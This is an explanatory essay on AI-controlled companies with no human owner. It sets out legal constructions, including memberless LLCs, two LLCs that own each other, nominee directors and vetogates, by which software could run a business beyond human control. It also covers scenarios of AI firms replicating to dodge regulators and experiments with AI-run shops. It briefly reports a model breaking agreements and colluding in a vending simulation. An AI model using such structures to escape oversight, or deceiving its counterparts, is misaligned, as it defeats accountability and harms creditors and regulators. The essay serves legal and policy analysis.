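# AI-controlled legal entities without human lifespans or location, and whether they pose distinct risks to legal systems

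## The concern and the terms it rests on

In most legal systems, a company can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. This arrangement rests on the assumption that humans make the company's decisions. An *algorithmic entity* is a company or similar body controlled by an AI system rather than a human. The term comes from the American law professor Lynn LoPucki, who argued in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that such entities would prosper first in crime and other anti-social business, because their advantage over human-controlled companies is greatest there.

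Suppose software runs a trading company that cheats its customers. A court orders the company to pay, but by then the money belongs to a second company, which the same software formed that morning in another country. The police find no director to arrest. The software will not age or become discouraged, and if the authorities close the second company, it can form a third. Neither the time nor the cost of registration would be much of an obstacle. When LoPucki wrote, Delaware sold a one-hour registration service for $1,000, and slower registrations elsewhere cost as little as $70.

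Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from AI, warn of "machine corporations" in *The Rights Monster* (2026). In their scenario, thousands of these companies register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or the European Union. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group files court challenges all at once, moves whatever assets the regulator could reach to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold those assets. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) summarises the scenario.

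So far this scenario is hypothetical. The Buenos Aires Times' *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari* (2026) reports that Argentina's government sent Congress a bill in May 2026 that would allow "automated companies", but no country yet had a full legal framework for companies managed by AI alone.

### Persons, companies and agents

A *legal person* is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, notes that the vast majority of legal systems recognise two forms. A *natural person* qualifies simply by being human. A *juridical person* is a non-human entity to which the law grants certain rights and duties, and the company is the usual example. American law also recognises partnerships, trusts and government agencies as juridical persons, but not ships, animals or trees.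 Indian law, however, recognises temples, and New Zealand law recognises a river.

Most companies also have *limited liability*. If the company cannot pay its debts, its owners lose only what they invested, and creditors cannot take their houses. This makes people more willing to invest, but anyone the company harms bears the loss if it has too little to pay what a court orders (lawyers call such a defendant *judgment-proof*). If owners use a company for fraud or injustice, a judge can "pierce the corporate veil" and hold them personally liable.

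An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts in the world with little human direction. Its *human principal* is the person or firm it acts for. Legally, the agent is property. It can already make a trade or negotiate a contract, but the deal binds the human principal. Chesterman compares this to a slip of the pen, which binds the writer rather than the pen.

This is why a company would be useful to an AI system that had no human principal or was trying to operate without one. Software on its own could lock people's files and collect a ransom in bitcoin. If it controlled a company, it could also rent an office with the proceeds, open a bank account and sue a customer who failed to pay, none of which it could do on its own. *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (Hoel, 2026) says that an AI running a company "inherits" the company's rights. LoPucki says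 more exactly that the company keeps the rights and the software exercises them.

### Legal status and moral worth

None of this requires the software to be conscious or to matter morally. Chesterman separates two kinds of reason for making something a legal person. *Instrumental* reasons concern convenience, since it is simpler to sue one company than four thousand shareholders. *Inherent* reasons concern worth, and human beings have rights because the law owes them those rights. Companies are legal persons for instrumental reasons. Hoel and Aguirre trace the distinction to Pope Innocent IV, whose commentary of 1250 is the traditional source of the *persona ficta*, or fictional person. On this view, a monastery could hold certain rights, but it held them differently from a monk because it had no soul.

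Recent work on AI makes the same separation. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a legal form for AI-run companies and call their reasoning "purely pragmatic". They argue that the law should be able to fine such a company because fines change behaviour, whether or not the AI feels anything. Others think the pragmatic approach has little future. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes a growing consensus that any good reason for AI personhood is a reason for the kind that carries fundamental rights. Both positions separate the practical case for personhood from the case for fundamental rights, and algorithmic entities raise only the practical question. A company run by a program with almost no intelligence would have the same legal standing as one run by a *superintelligence*, an AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

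Company status still carries substantial rights. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) distinguishes "thin" personhood, chiefly the power to own property, make contracts and sue, from the "thick" personhood of citizens, which includes free speech and the vote. This distinction does not fully fit the United States, where companies cannot vote but, according to LoPucki's inventory, have rights to free speech, spending on political campaigns and protection from unreasonable searches.

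### Four facts about people

Legal restraint relies on four facts about human beings, so ordinary that statutes rarely mention them.

People die. Wealth and purposes pass within decades to heirs, who may want something else.

Courts enforce their orders through officials who have power over a territory. Because a person is always physically somewhere, anyone who wants to escape those orders has to leave that territory.

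People can suffer punishment, most clearly through prison but also through disgrace before friends and colleagues. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), AI systems do not yet have bodies or feelings that a penalty could affect strongly enough to make the systems obey.

People can also tell one another apart. Each person has one body, linked to one name and one record, so the law can penalize the person responsible. An AI system's goals aren't tied to a single body in this way. Arbel and colleagues point out that even one conversation with a language model can move between computer chips in different parts of the world, and that AI systems can copy themselves, merge or vanish.

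The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made a longer list of what he called "super-properties", which artificial entities have and natural persons lack. In the account of Yampolskiy (2018), in *Human Indignity*, these entities:

- are effectively immortal;
- have no physical form;
- are open to optimisation;
- grow more capable as they accumulate money and computing power;
- are far more flexible than living things in their needs for energy, temperature and storage;
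- lie beyond legal punishment or termination, since prison, corporal punishment and the death penalty do not apply to them.

The list conflates the company with the software that controls it. A company has no body and no natural lifespan, whoever runs it. Optimisation applies to the software. A state can dissolve a company, which ends the entity that owned the property and signed the contracts, but this doesn't delete the software, which may by then be running another company. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) is therefore wrong to treat the problem of shutting down AI-run companies as already solved because states can dissolve them. Yampolskiy makes the opposite mistake and gives dissolution too little weight.

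### The objection from ordinary companies

Yampolskiy's comparison is with human beings, but as the legal scholar James Boyle writes, "We already have artificial people with legal personality. They are called corporations" (Boyle (2024), in *Is AI on Its Way to Gaining Rights?*). A company can exist indefinitely and form other companies at will. It can register in one country and operate in another, under the company law of the place where it registered. It can also hide the people behind it. In 2018, by LoPucki's account, most American states sold companies without learning who the buyers were, and shell companies had bought three quarters of the Los Angeles homes sold for more than $5 million over three years. Some non-profit companies have no owners at all, only a board that picks its own successors.

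The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that human executives can go to prison and AI systems cannot. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, replied in a 2026 statement that judges cannot jail companies either. Courts fine companies, take their assets or dissolve them, and Milei argued that they could do the same to companies that AI runs (reported in the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*). Human control does not guarantee decency either. *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (The Irish Times, 2026) gives the example of the Dutch East India Company, whose human officers slaughtered the people of the Banda Islands for refusing to trade with it alone.

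Shawn Bayern, the legal scholar who first described how software might control an LLC with no members, made the strongest version of the objection, which LoPucki quotes in order to answer it. Bayern argued that software does not need its own company when it can do the same things with "a single willing collaborator". Any human who owns a company may already follow a program's instructions in everything. On this view, if that is lawful, removing the human does not let the software do anything new.

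LoPucki replied that taking the human away is the whole danger, and gave three reasons, which are not equally good.

The first is ruthlessness. LoPucki thought that almost any human controller would stop somewhere, while software would lack sympathy unless someone had programmed it in. The Banda Islands show how much harm people can do before they stop, and his exception for programmed sympathy implies that how ruthless an entity would be depends on its software.

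Deterrence is a better reason. A human who plans a fraud through a company risks prison, while software risks only the resources it spends. Markovic argues that an AI-run company gains by breaking a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine, while a human-run competitor must also consider the chance that someone goes to jail. Milei answered that bankruptcy would deter an AI agent if the agent valued its own survival or resources. Arbel and colleagues think nearly any capable agent would, since it needs money, energy and computing power whatever its goal is. LoPucki had accepted that such an entity might protect itself as a means to its goal. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it sounds. Fines can deter software from using a particular method, but they lack the added threat of prison for a person.

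The third reason, replication, seems the strongest. Someone who wants ten separate human-run companies must either recruit ten trustworthy people, which is slow and risky, or put one person in charge of all ten, which gives a court grounds to treat them as one. Software can run all ten through copies of itself. A court could in principle treat the copies as a single controller too, but it would first have to discover that they were copies. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank raises a financial concern in an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Because AI entities cost almost nothing to create, owners can split a risky business among many of them, each with too little money to pay for the harm it does. And because many would run on the same underlying model, one defect could make them all cause harm at once.

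By the test this exchange yields, a risk is distinct to AI-controlled entities only if it would not arise, or would be much smaller, in a company that people run. Perpetual existence alone does not meet the test, because any company can have it. Having no one to imprison does, to the extent that company directors actually go to prison. Most differences will be matters of degree. The comparison has to be with companies as people actually run them, including shell companies and companies with front men, because almost any risk would look new beside a model company with conscientious directors.

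### Three cases

Much of the public argument goes wrong because "AI-run company" can mean three different things.

In one arrangement, a human-run firm uses AI as a tool. The firm may let software set its prices and answer its customers, but its directors remain in office and accountable. The concern is that people will blame the AI for harm. California has barred one form of that defense since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue that the AI caused the harm on its own.

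In another arrangement, AI controls an entity that humans own. Arbel and colleagues designed an "A-corp" that identifiable humans must own and AI systems run. It acts in law only when an AI presents its digital certificate. Delaware's proposed entity, in which an AI agent could own property and sign contracts inside a supervised trial scheme (Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*), also belongs here as long as a human stands behind its single member. The characteristic danger is that the entity shields its owners from liability. Brakel describes a firm that sets up an AI entity, lets it take risks the firm would not take itself, and allows it to fail when things go wrong. Firms have long used subsidiaries this way, and there is still a human for a court to pursue.

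In the last case, AI controls an entity with no human behind it. This is an algorithmic entity in LoPucki's strict sense, meaning that the software makes the decisions without human participation and its creator can no longer modify it. Harari's fear of corporations with "no human behind" and LoPucki's reply to Bayern both concern this case. An A-corp whose owner can withdraw the certificate falls outside the definition.

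The line between the second case and the third is easier to define than to enforce, because an owner may never look at what the software does or may lack the skill to understand it. Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable human with real control over it, but they admit they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as that human.

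## How software can control a company with no human member

Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, argued that the laws of several American states already allowed a company with no human behind it, probably by accident. Such a company would be a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible company form whose owners are called members. Members run an LLC under an *operating agreement*, a private contract that settles who decides what, and most states let them put almost anything in it.

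### Bayern's construction

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

1. A person, the founder, forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC will act as a particular piece of software determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the machinery that runs the software and any rights in the code.
4. The founder withdraws.

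The company then owns the software that runs it, and nobody inside the company has the authority to overrule the software. Outsiders keep their usual powers, so a regulator can still act against the company and the state can still try to dissolve it.

Software can control a company mainly through the operating agreement. Software cannot make a contract, but people can agree to follow its output, and courts already enforce such agreements. For example, a firm may pay its owners by a formula that a program calculates and none of the owners understands. Bayern's main article on the subject, *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017), calls agreements "isomorphic with algorithms", meaning that a contract can give legal effect to any state a program is in, provided people can tell what that state is. The program can be simple, and Bayern thought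 one that resold cloud storage would be enough. Lawsuits would be harder for it to handle, because a company that fails to answer one loses by default, but the founder could retain a lawyer in advance with power only to defend the company.

Anyone who does this gives away the business along with control of it. Bayern imagined founders who enjoyed the technical challenge or wanted a service that ran at cost. LoPucki expected a wider range of motives, from philanthropy to terrorism, and added the hope of escaping blame for what the software later did. But as Bayern points out, an LLC does not excuse a developer's own negligence, so someone who released a dangerous system could still owe damages. Criminal liability is more doubtful, because if the founder set a general goal such as profit and the software pursued it by criminal means, prosecutors might be unable to prove that the founder intended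 the crime.

### When the last member leaves

The founder's withdrawal is the disputed step. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act (RULLCA). Under that statute, an LLC ordinarily dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. The grace period covers everyday gaps in membership, as in Bayern's example of a family LLC whose surviving parent dies and whose children have thirty days to decide whether to become members.

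Bayern's argument depends on whether a founder can override the 90-day rule. Some rules in a company statute are mandatory, while others are defaults that the owners can replace by agreement. RULLCA's list of mandatory rules includes dissolution by a court for fraud or oppression but not the 90-day rule, which a 2013 official comment classes as a default. Bayern concludes that an operating agreement can lengthen the period or abolish it. New York's statute allows a gap of 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". Virginia lets people form an LLC with no members and sets no default limit on how long it can stay that way.

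If a court disagreed and held that the LLC had dissolved on the ninetieth day, the company would still exist during a winding-up period, when it would collect what it is owed, pay its debts and still be able to bring and defend lawsuits. Winding up can last for years, and people who are not members can manage it. Bayern thinks software could manage it too, though only to close the business down.

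### Two LLCs that own each other

A variant avoids the question of whether an LLC can have no members. The founder forms two LLCs, A and B, and gives each an operating agreement that defers to the software. The founder then makes A a member of B and B a member of A, and withdraws from both. Each LLC now has one member, as the statutes seem to require, but no human member.

LoPucki doubted Bayern's reading of the statutes on memberless LLCs but accepted this arrangement, which he called a "dyad". He thought it would probably work in all or nearly all US jurisdictions, because American LLC statutes let one company be a member of another. Corporate law partly guards against circular ownership. In Delaware, for instance, a subsidiary cannot vote the shares it holds in its parent, which stops managers from using the subsidiary to keep themselves in office. LLC statutes typically have no such rule.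 Adding one would make little difference, because under the two operating agreements the software decides everything and neither LLC needs to vote.

Algorithmic entities therefore do not depend on Bayern's boldest claim, because a court could reject the zero-member LLC and still have no obvious ground for rejecting the pair.

### Corporations and partnerships

Bayern thought an ordinary corporation would not work, because corporation statutes require a board of human directors. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* would also keep AI managers out of corporations, which have larger effects on outsiders, and allow them only in other kinds of private firms, where the law already accepts a legal person as manager.

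Delaware's statute requires a corporation to have a board of directors unless the statute itself or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. LoPucki thought this requirement was much weaker than it looked, and he registered a company to test it. His certificate provided that BA 230 Corporation would have no board and that an LLC would manage it. Delaware's Secretary of State granted the charter, which is good evidence of what a registry will accept, though a court could still read the statute differently.

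If LoPucki is right, two Delaware corporations can manage each other under the direction of one program. The Model Business Corporation Act, a template for state corporation law, also makes software control possible because it allows shareholders to abolish the board by agreement. A sole shareholder can do this alone, and that shareholder can be another company. Software control is even easier to arrange through a partnership. A limited partnership needs two partners, but both can be shell companies, which lawyers already routinely use as partners.

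Where the law requires a human director, software could hire one. *Nominee directors* serve for a fee and do what their client wants. Records from four tax havens listed two people who each held more than 4,000 directorships. Directors have a legal duty to act in what they believe to be the company's best interests, so a nominee who merely obeys is breaking the law. LoPucki gives ample evidence that nominees obey anyway. In Delaware, a majority shareholder can also remove a director immediately and without warning. A software-controlled company could use this power against any director who refused an instruction.

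Companies that sell shares to the public are an exception. Investors expect prominent people on the board, and anyone who controls more than 5 percent of the shares must disclose who they are. LoPucki concluded that an algorithmic entity could control such a company in secret only by committing securities fraud.

### Company law outside the United States

LoPucki also examined eight jurisdictions abroad, choosing in each the common company form most open to control by software. All eight forms required at least one owner from the start but allowed that owner to be another company. The table gives his findings as of 2018, from the most receptive form to the least.

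| Company form | Can two companies own each other? | Humans the company must have |
|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands LLC | Yes | None |
| Ras Al Khaimah offshore company (United Arab Emirates) | Weak prohibition | None |
| UK company | No | One director |
| Chinese LLC | Yes | One director and one supervisor |
| German GmbH (the German LLC) | Yes | One director |
| Japanese LLC | Yes | One representative |
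| Indian limited liability partnership | Yes | Two designated partners |
| Swiss LLC | No | One managing director |

LoPucki judged that, outside China and Switzerland, the humans these rules require are mere agents whom the software could instruct. India's designated partners do little except file papers, but they are personally liable for penalties the partnership incurs under the statute. The authorities can therefore punish them even though they do not control the partnership. This preserves some deterrence, because people who face penalties may refuse to serve a company they cannot supervise.

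For three European countries, Bayern, Burri and colleagues (2017), in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, give a closer and more cautious analysis.

German scholars have argued since 1915 about the *Kein-Mann-GmbH*, a company that has lost its last member, for example by acquiring all its own shares. Most now think such a company can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves. A main objection to letting it exist permanently is that nobody would be there to make its decisions. Bayern and colleagues observe that software could make them. German law still requires a human director, however. Bayern and colleagues also believe that a GmbH's sole member must be human, whereas LoPucki says it can be a company. The statutory wording they quote refers only to "one person or several persons", which seems to support LoPucki's reading.

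Swiss law is stricter. A company cannot own all of itself, directly or through a subsidiary, and its human directors have duties they cannot delegate. A director could in practice leave every decision to software, but a court might then hold the director liable for those decisions as if the director had made them. A Swiss foundation never has members, but it needs a board of human trustees, normally at least three, and a purpose that benefits someone other than the software. A public authority also supervises it permanently.

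In the United Kingdom, a company must have at least one human director, but a limited liability partnership need not have any human members. Two companies can form such a partnership and agree to adopt the software's acts as the partnership's own. If both companies withdrew at the same time, no rule would end the partnership automatically. But it would probably not last, because a creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and the registrar could eventually strike it off because nobody would be left to sign the accounts. Bayern and colleagues thought the partnership would do better if the two companies stayed.

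### Would American courts accept it?

Matthew Scherer has persistently criticised the zero-member LLC, most fully in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). According to Bayern, Scherer argues mainly from statutory definitions. New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so on this argument an LLC that loses its last member stops being an LLC. Statutes based on RULLCA describe LLCs as managed by members or by managers, which seems to assume that every LLC has one or the other. Bayern sees a simpler argument behind these points, that courts would find a zero-member LLC absurd and refuse to allow it.

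Bayern has good answers on the definitions. New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the same statute provides for LLCs without members. RULLCA defines a member-managed LLC as any LLC that is not manager-managed, so the term does not imply that the LLC has members. RULLCA's drafters also deliberately allowed "shelf" LLCs, which lawyers form without members and keep until someone wants to use them.

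Bayern is less convincing about how long a memberless LLC can last. A shelf company lacks members only until its first ones join, and the family LLC only until the children do. Bayern admits that a shelf company is different from one meant to run itself. A judge could agree that an operating agreement may change the 90-day limit on having no members, but doubt that the drafters meant to let it remove the limit permanently. According to LoPucki, Scherer holds a similar view, that memberless LLCs can exist but only briefly.

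Bayern responds to the objection that this result is absurd by asking how the question would ever reach a judge. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover who owns it. The neighbours have suffered no legal wrong, and it would be strange to return the house to a seller who has already been paid. Bayern adds that lawyers once regarded the one-person company as a loophole too, and it is now common.

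Bayern's example favors his argument because nobody in it has lost anything. If the LLC had defrauded a customer, a judge could not pierce the corporate veil to reach the members' assets, because there would be no members. Bayern replies that the law should then deal with the fraud and leave the company's form alone. That may be sensible policy, but in his essay he is predicting what courts will do, and a judge with a defrauded plaintiff has a reason to read the statute narrowly.

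By 2019 Vermont had allowed blockchain technology, a shared digital ledger, to govern LLCs "in whole or in part". Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, reports that several states had changed their laws to accommodate businesses that operate entirely through computer code. Wyoming allows a decentralised autonomous organisation, a group that typically pools digital assets for a shared goal, to register as an LLC. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a law clinic exploring, as a legal theory, whether an AI could be the managing member of such an LLC or hold a share in it. Idaho and Utah, however, have passed laws against AI personhood, which *Legal Personhood of Potential People* discusses. None of these developments is a court ruling that an LLC can continue indefinitely with no human member.

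### Why one passive human may be enough

If a court did insist on a human member, the founder could stay on as the LLC's only member and never interfere. Bayern notes in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that everyone accepts single-member LLCs. The founder would then serve as what Bayern elsewhere called a "single willing collaborator".

In his longer essay of the same year, Bayern noted that a sole member can normally rewrite the operating agreement at any time and take the company's money, so the software would be independent only as long as the founder allowed it. He therefore proposed procedural obstacles, which political scientists call *vetogates*, to make the members powerless without removing them.

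A founder could pay 1,000 people who don't know one another a small sum each to join an LLC. The operating agreement would require 990 of them to approve any new business decision or any change to the agreement. If the founder paid twenty members another small sum to promise to always vote no, at most 980 could vote yes, so nothing could pass and the software would keep running the company. A court can dissolve a deadlocked LLC if a member asks, but courts rarely do, and private contracts could discourage members from asking. A founder with a few reliable friends would not need so many members. Four people could require unanimous consent for any interference and sign contracts promising not to interfere.

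Bayern asks how an LLC with no members differs from one whose thousands of members can act only unanimously. The two differ very little in terms of control. They differ somewhat for enforcement, because investigators can question a human member, who may decide to cooperate. But threatening a member with prison will not stop the software if the member has no power to stop it. Legally requiring every company to have a human member would therefore achieve little unless that person could also overrule the software.

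This partly supports the objection that ordinary companies already pose the same problem. American law lets people give up control of an LLC whether or not software takes over, and Bayern notes that the "algorithm" in his construction could be a written procedure that humans carry out. LoPucki replies that a human controller can be frightened or shamed into stopping, but this holds only where the human has kept the power to stop, and many human-owned companies could formally lack such a person. Capable software makes the arrangement more useful, because a fixed written procedure cannot run a complicated business for long unless someone revises it.

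A cruder method is to form an LLC with no members and, if the registry asks for a name, give a false one. Operating agreements are private, and founders generally do not have to file them, so an outsider would have to suspect the arrangement and then prove it.

### Companies that form companies

Every version so far needs a human to act once, at the beginning, but after that a company can take the human's place. Bayern, quoted by LoPucki, compared legal personhood to fire: "it can be granted by anyone who already has it". An LLC under software control can form a second LLC, become its first member, adopt an operating agreement that defers to another program, and withdraw.

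LoPucki also suggested that a founder worried about later claims could set up a temporary company to create the algorithmic entity, give up any rights in it and dissolve. No one would then have a claim to own the entity, and the founder would have some protection from a lawsuit for failing to supervise it.

When an ordinary company forms another, it usually keeps the shares, so an investigator who traces the ownership upwards will eventually find a person. In Bayern's construction each parent withdraws, and the investigator finds only a company with no owner or two companies that own each other. A law that punished people for founding such companies would apply to the first founder and perhaps to nobody afterwards. One permissive state could be enough to start the process, since other states generally accept the internal rules of a company formed elsewhere. Each new company would still have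 to pay for registration, computing power and, if sued, a lawyer, so the number that could survive would depend on how much money the software could make.

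## Whether AI agents can earn their own income

A human who pays the bills of a software-controlled company can close it by ceasing to pay, whatever the operating agreement says. LoPucki therefore made income a condition of independence. In 2018, LoPucki thought AI researchers might already have met that condition, since programs could beat the best human players at chess and Go. By then, commentators had proposed several businesses for software to run, including data storage, bike rental, online gambling and vending machines.

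*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that finds its own funding, pays for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. It then harms someone, and there is no human to hold responsible. Because the system has its own income, however, a court would have something to seize. The paper suggests taking its operating capital, much as courts seize ships whose owners are out of reach.

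### What independence would cost

AI providers bill by the *token*, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Agents use many tokens because they reread their instructions and everything that has happened so far before each step. In programming work, this rereading costs more than the text the agent writes, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). Jiaxin Pei, a research scientist there, says that agents cannot predict their own token costs, which makes it harder for a business to set prices.

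A rough budget for a single vending machine gives an idea of the scale. The workload comes from Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending business that Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, uses to evaluate models. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens of output, and the agent can process about 69,000 tokens at once. Token prices are for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* lists at $10 to $50 per million tokens. The budget uses the lower price for tokens the agent reads and the higher price for tokens it writes, and assumes the agent rereads a full 69,000 tokens for every message. The figures for restocking, legal and registration costs are guesses.

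| Yearly cost | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Reading (207 to 414 million tokens) | $2,070 | $4,140 |
| Writing (60 to 100 million tokens) | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| Daily fee for the machine ($2) | $730 | $730 |
| Restocking, one hour a week at $25 | $1,300 | $1,300 |
| Registration, tax filing and a lawyer on call | $1,500 | $4,500 |
| Total | $8,600 | $15,670 |

If the goods cost half of what customers pay for them, the machine must sell $47 to $86 worth a day. An online service with the same workload but no stock, machine or restocking to pay for would need to earn only $18 to $37 a day.

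Computing is the largest cost and the least certain. Particle's *Token Economics Dominate as Agent Workflows Scale* reports that Peter Steinberger, who develops the agent software OpenClaw, published a 30-day bill of $1.305 million for 603 billion tokens, or about $2.16 per million. Steinberger said that turning off a faster mode would have cut the bill to roughly $300,000, or 50 cents per million. At those rates, a year's computing for the vending machine would cost roughly $130 to $1,100. But OpenAI covered Steinberger's bill, and an independent entity could not rely on such a sponsor.

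A company without owners has one advantage in that it never has to make a profit. An algorithmic entity could indefinitely run a shop that only broke even, which investors would eventually close. It would still need savings for bad months, since nobody would be obliged to rescue it.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

The first well-documented attempt used one of the businesses on LoPucki's list. In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, in 2025, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler.

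The shop lost money. Claudius turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave discount codes to almost anyone who argued for one. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius said it would end discounts but offered them again within days.

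The second phase described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) went better. Newer models ran the shop, which expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedures that required Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and Anthropic noted that it ran on the same model as Claudius and shared its blind spots. Companies that plan to have copies of one program supervise each other may face the same problem.

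Humans still delivered the goods, and Claudius could not pay for purchases without asking one of them. They also kept it out of legal trouble. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until a member of staff told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. An algorithmic entity would have had no colleague to step in. Anthropic's account of the profits also mentions no charge for the model's own computing, which is the largest item in the budget above.

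The customers were friendly colleagues, and many had grown tired of trying to trick the agent. When Anthropic lent the system to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt.

### A simulated year

Andon Labs uses simulations to compare models under the same conditions. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, finding suppliers, negotiating by email and paying a $2 daily fee. It goes bankrupt if it misses the fee for ten days. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries fail and customers ask for refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. No human helps the agent, but it also doesn't have to win over real customers, because a formula calculates sales from price, weather, season and day of the week.

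Scores have risen quickly. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of just over $8,000, against just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. By the summer, Claude Opus 5 had averaged $11,182 in a version where three models ran competing machines, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that it did so partly by breaking 11 agreements with its rivals. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000 in the version without rivals, so the best models still earn less than half of the available money.

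Even so, $11,182 may be enough for the agent to support itself. Its instructions include a charge of $100 per million output tokens, twice the highest price in the budget above. If the simulation deducts that charge from the balance, Opus 5 paid for its own computing and had money left over. It would then have passed the test of independence, though only in a simulation where a formula generates the customers.

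### Two real shops

In 2026 Andon Labs tried the same thing with a physical shop in San Francisco. Andon Market sells books, candles and snacks, and is run by Luna, an agent built on Claude. Luna started with $100,000, a corporate credit card and internet access. It handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

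Five months after the opening, an SFGate reporter found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon. The $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of Luna's tokens, according to passages quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). At that rate the money would run out in the spring of 2027, about two years before the lease does. In an interview that Slashdot also quotes, one attendant described more or less running the shop himself while the AI kept a checklist. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written.

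In Stockholm, an agent named Mona, running on Google's Gemini, manages a café. Mona set the business up competently: it arranged electricity and internet service, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It was worse at ordering supplies. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered bread too late, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Andon Labs suspected that earlier orders had dropped out of the text Mona could still see. Citing the Associated Press, Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that in roughly its first month the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget.

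Part of that spending went on setting up, so the later figures are a fairer test. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the café was recording fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in. Better memory would stop the surplus gloves, but it's less clear that it would bring in customers. A human owner with the same location and stock might have failed too, and Andon Labs did not run a second shop under a human manager for comparison.

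### Gifts and cryptocurrency

An entity that does not trade could still pay its bills if someone gave it money to invest. At a 4 percent return, about $165,000 to $340,000 would cover the online version of the budget every year, and the fund would grow if returns exceeded costs. Many founders could afford that, and the software would not need to be good at business.

Truth Terminal, the best-known AI system with a fortune attached to it, got its money roughly this way. Andy Ayrey, a developer in New Zealand, put the chatbot on the social network X in 2024. That July, the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. In October, an anonymous person launched GOAT, a joke cryptocurrency that drew on the chatbot's posts. The chatbot promoted GOAT, people sent coins to the chatbot's digital wallet, and the contents were soon worth more than $1 million on paper.

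Ayrey controlled Truth Terminal's wallet, although news reports called the chatbot an AI millionaire. Software cannot own property, so the coins legally had to belong to a person or company, most plausibly Ayrey. The money came from a gift and from speculators who enjoyed the joke, rather than from a business. Another chatbot could not rely on receiving such a gift or attracting such speculators.

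The technology does not require a human like Ayrey to control the wallet. A blockchain accepts any payment signed with the right digital key, regardless of whether a human or a program holds it. A founder could give software sole control of a wallet today, and a court order would not move the coins unless someone could find the key. If an LLC owned the wallet and the software ran the LLC, the LLC would both legally own the money and control it in practice, and no human would do either. Truth Terminal is evidence that people will send money to a program, but not that a program has held money free of human control.

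### Bank accounts and signatures

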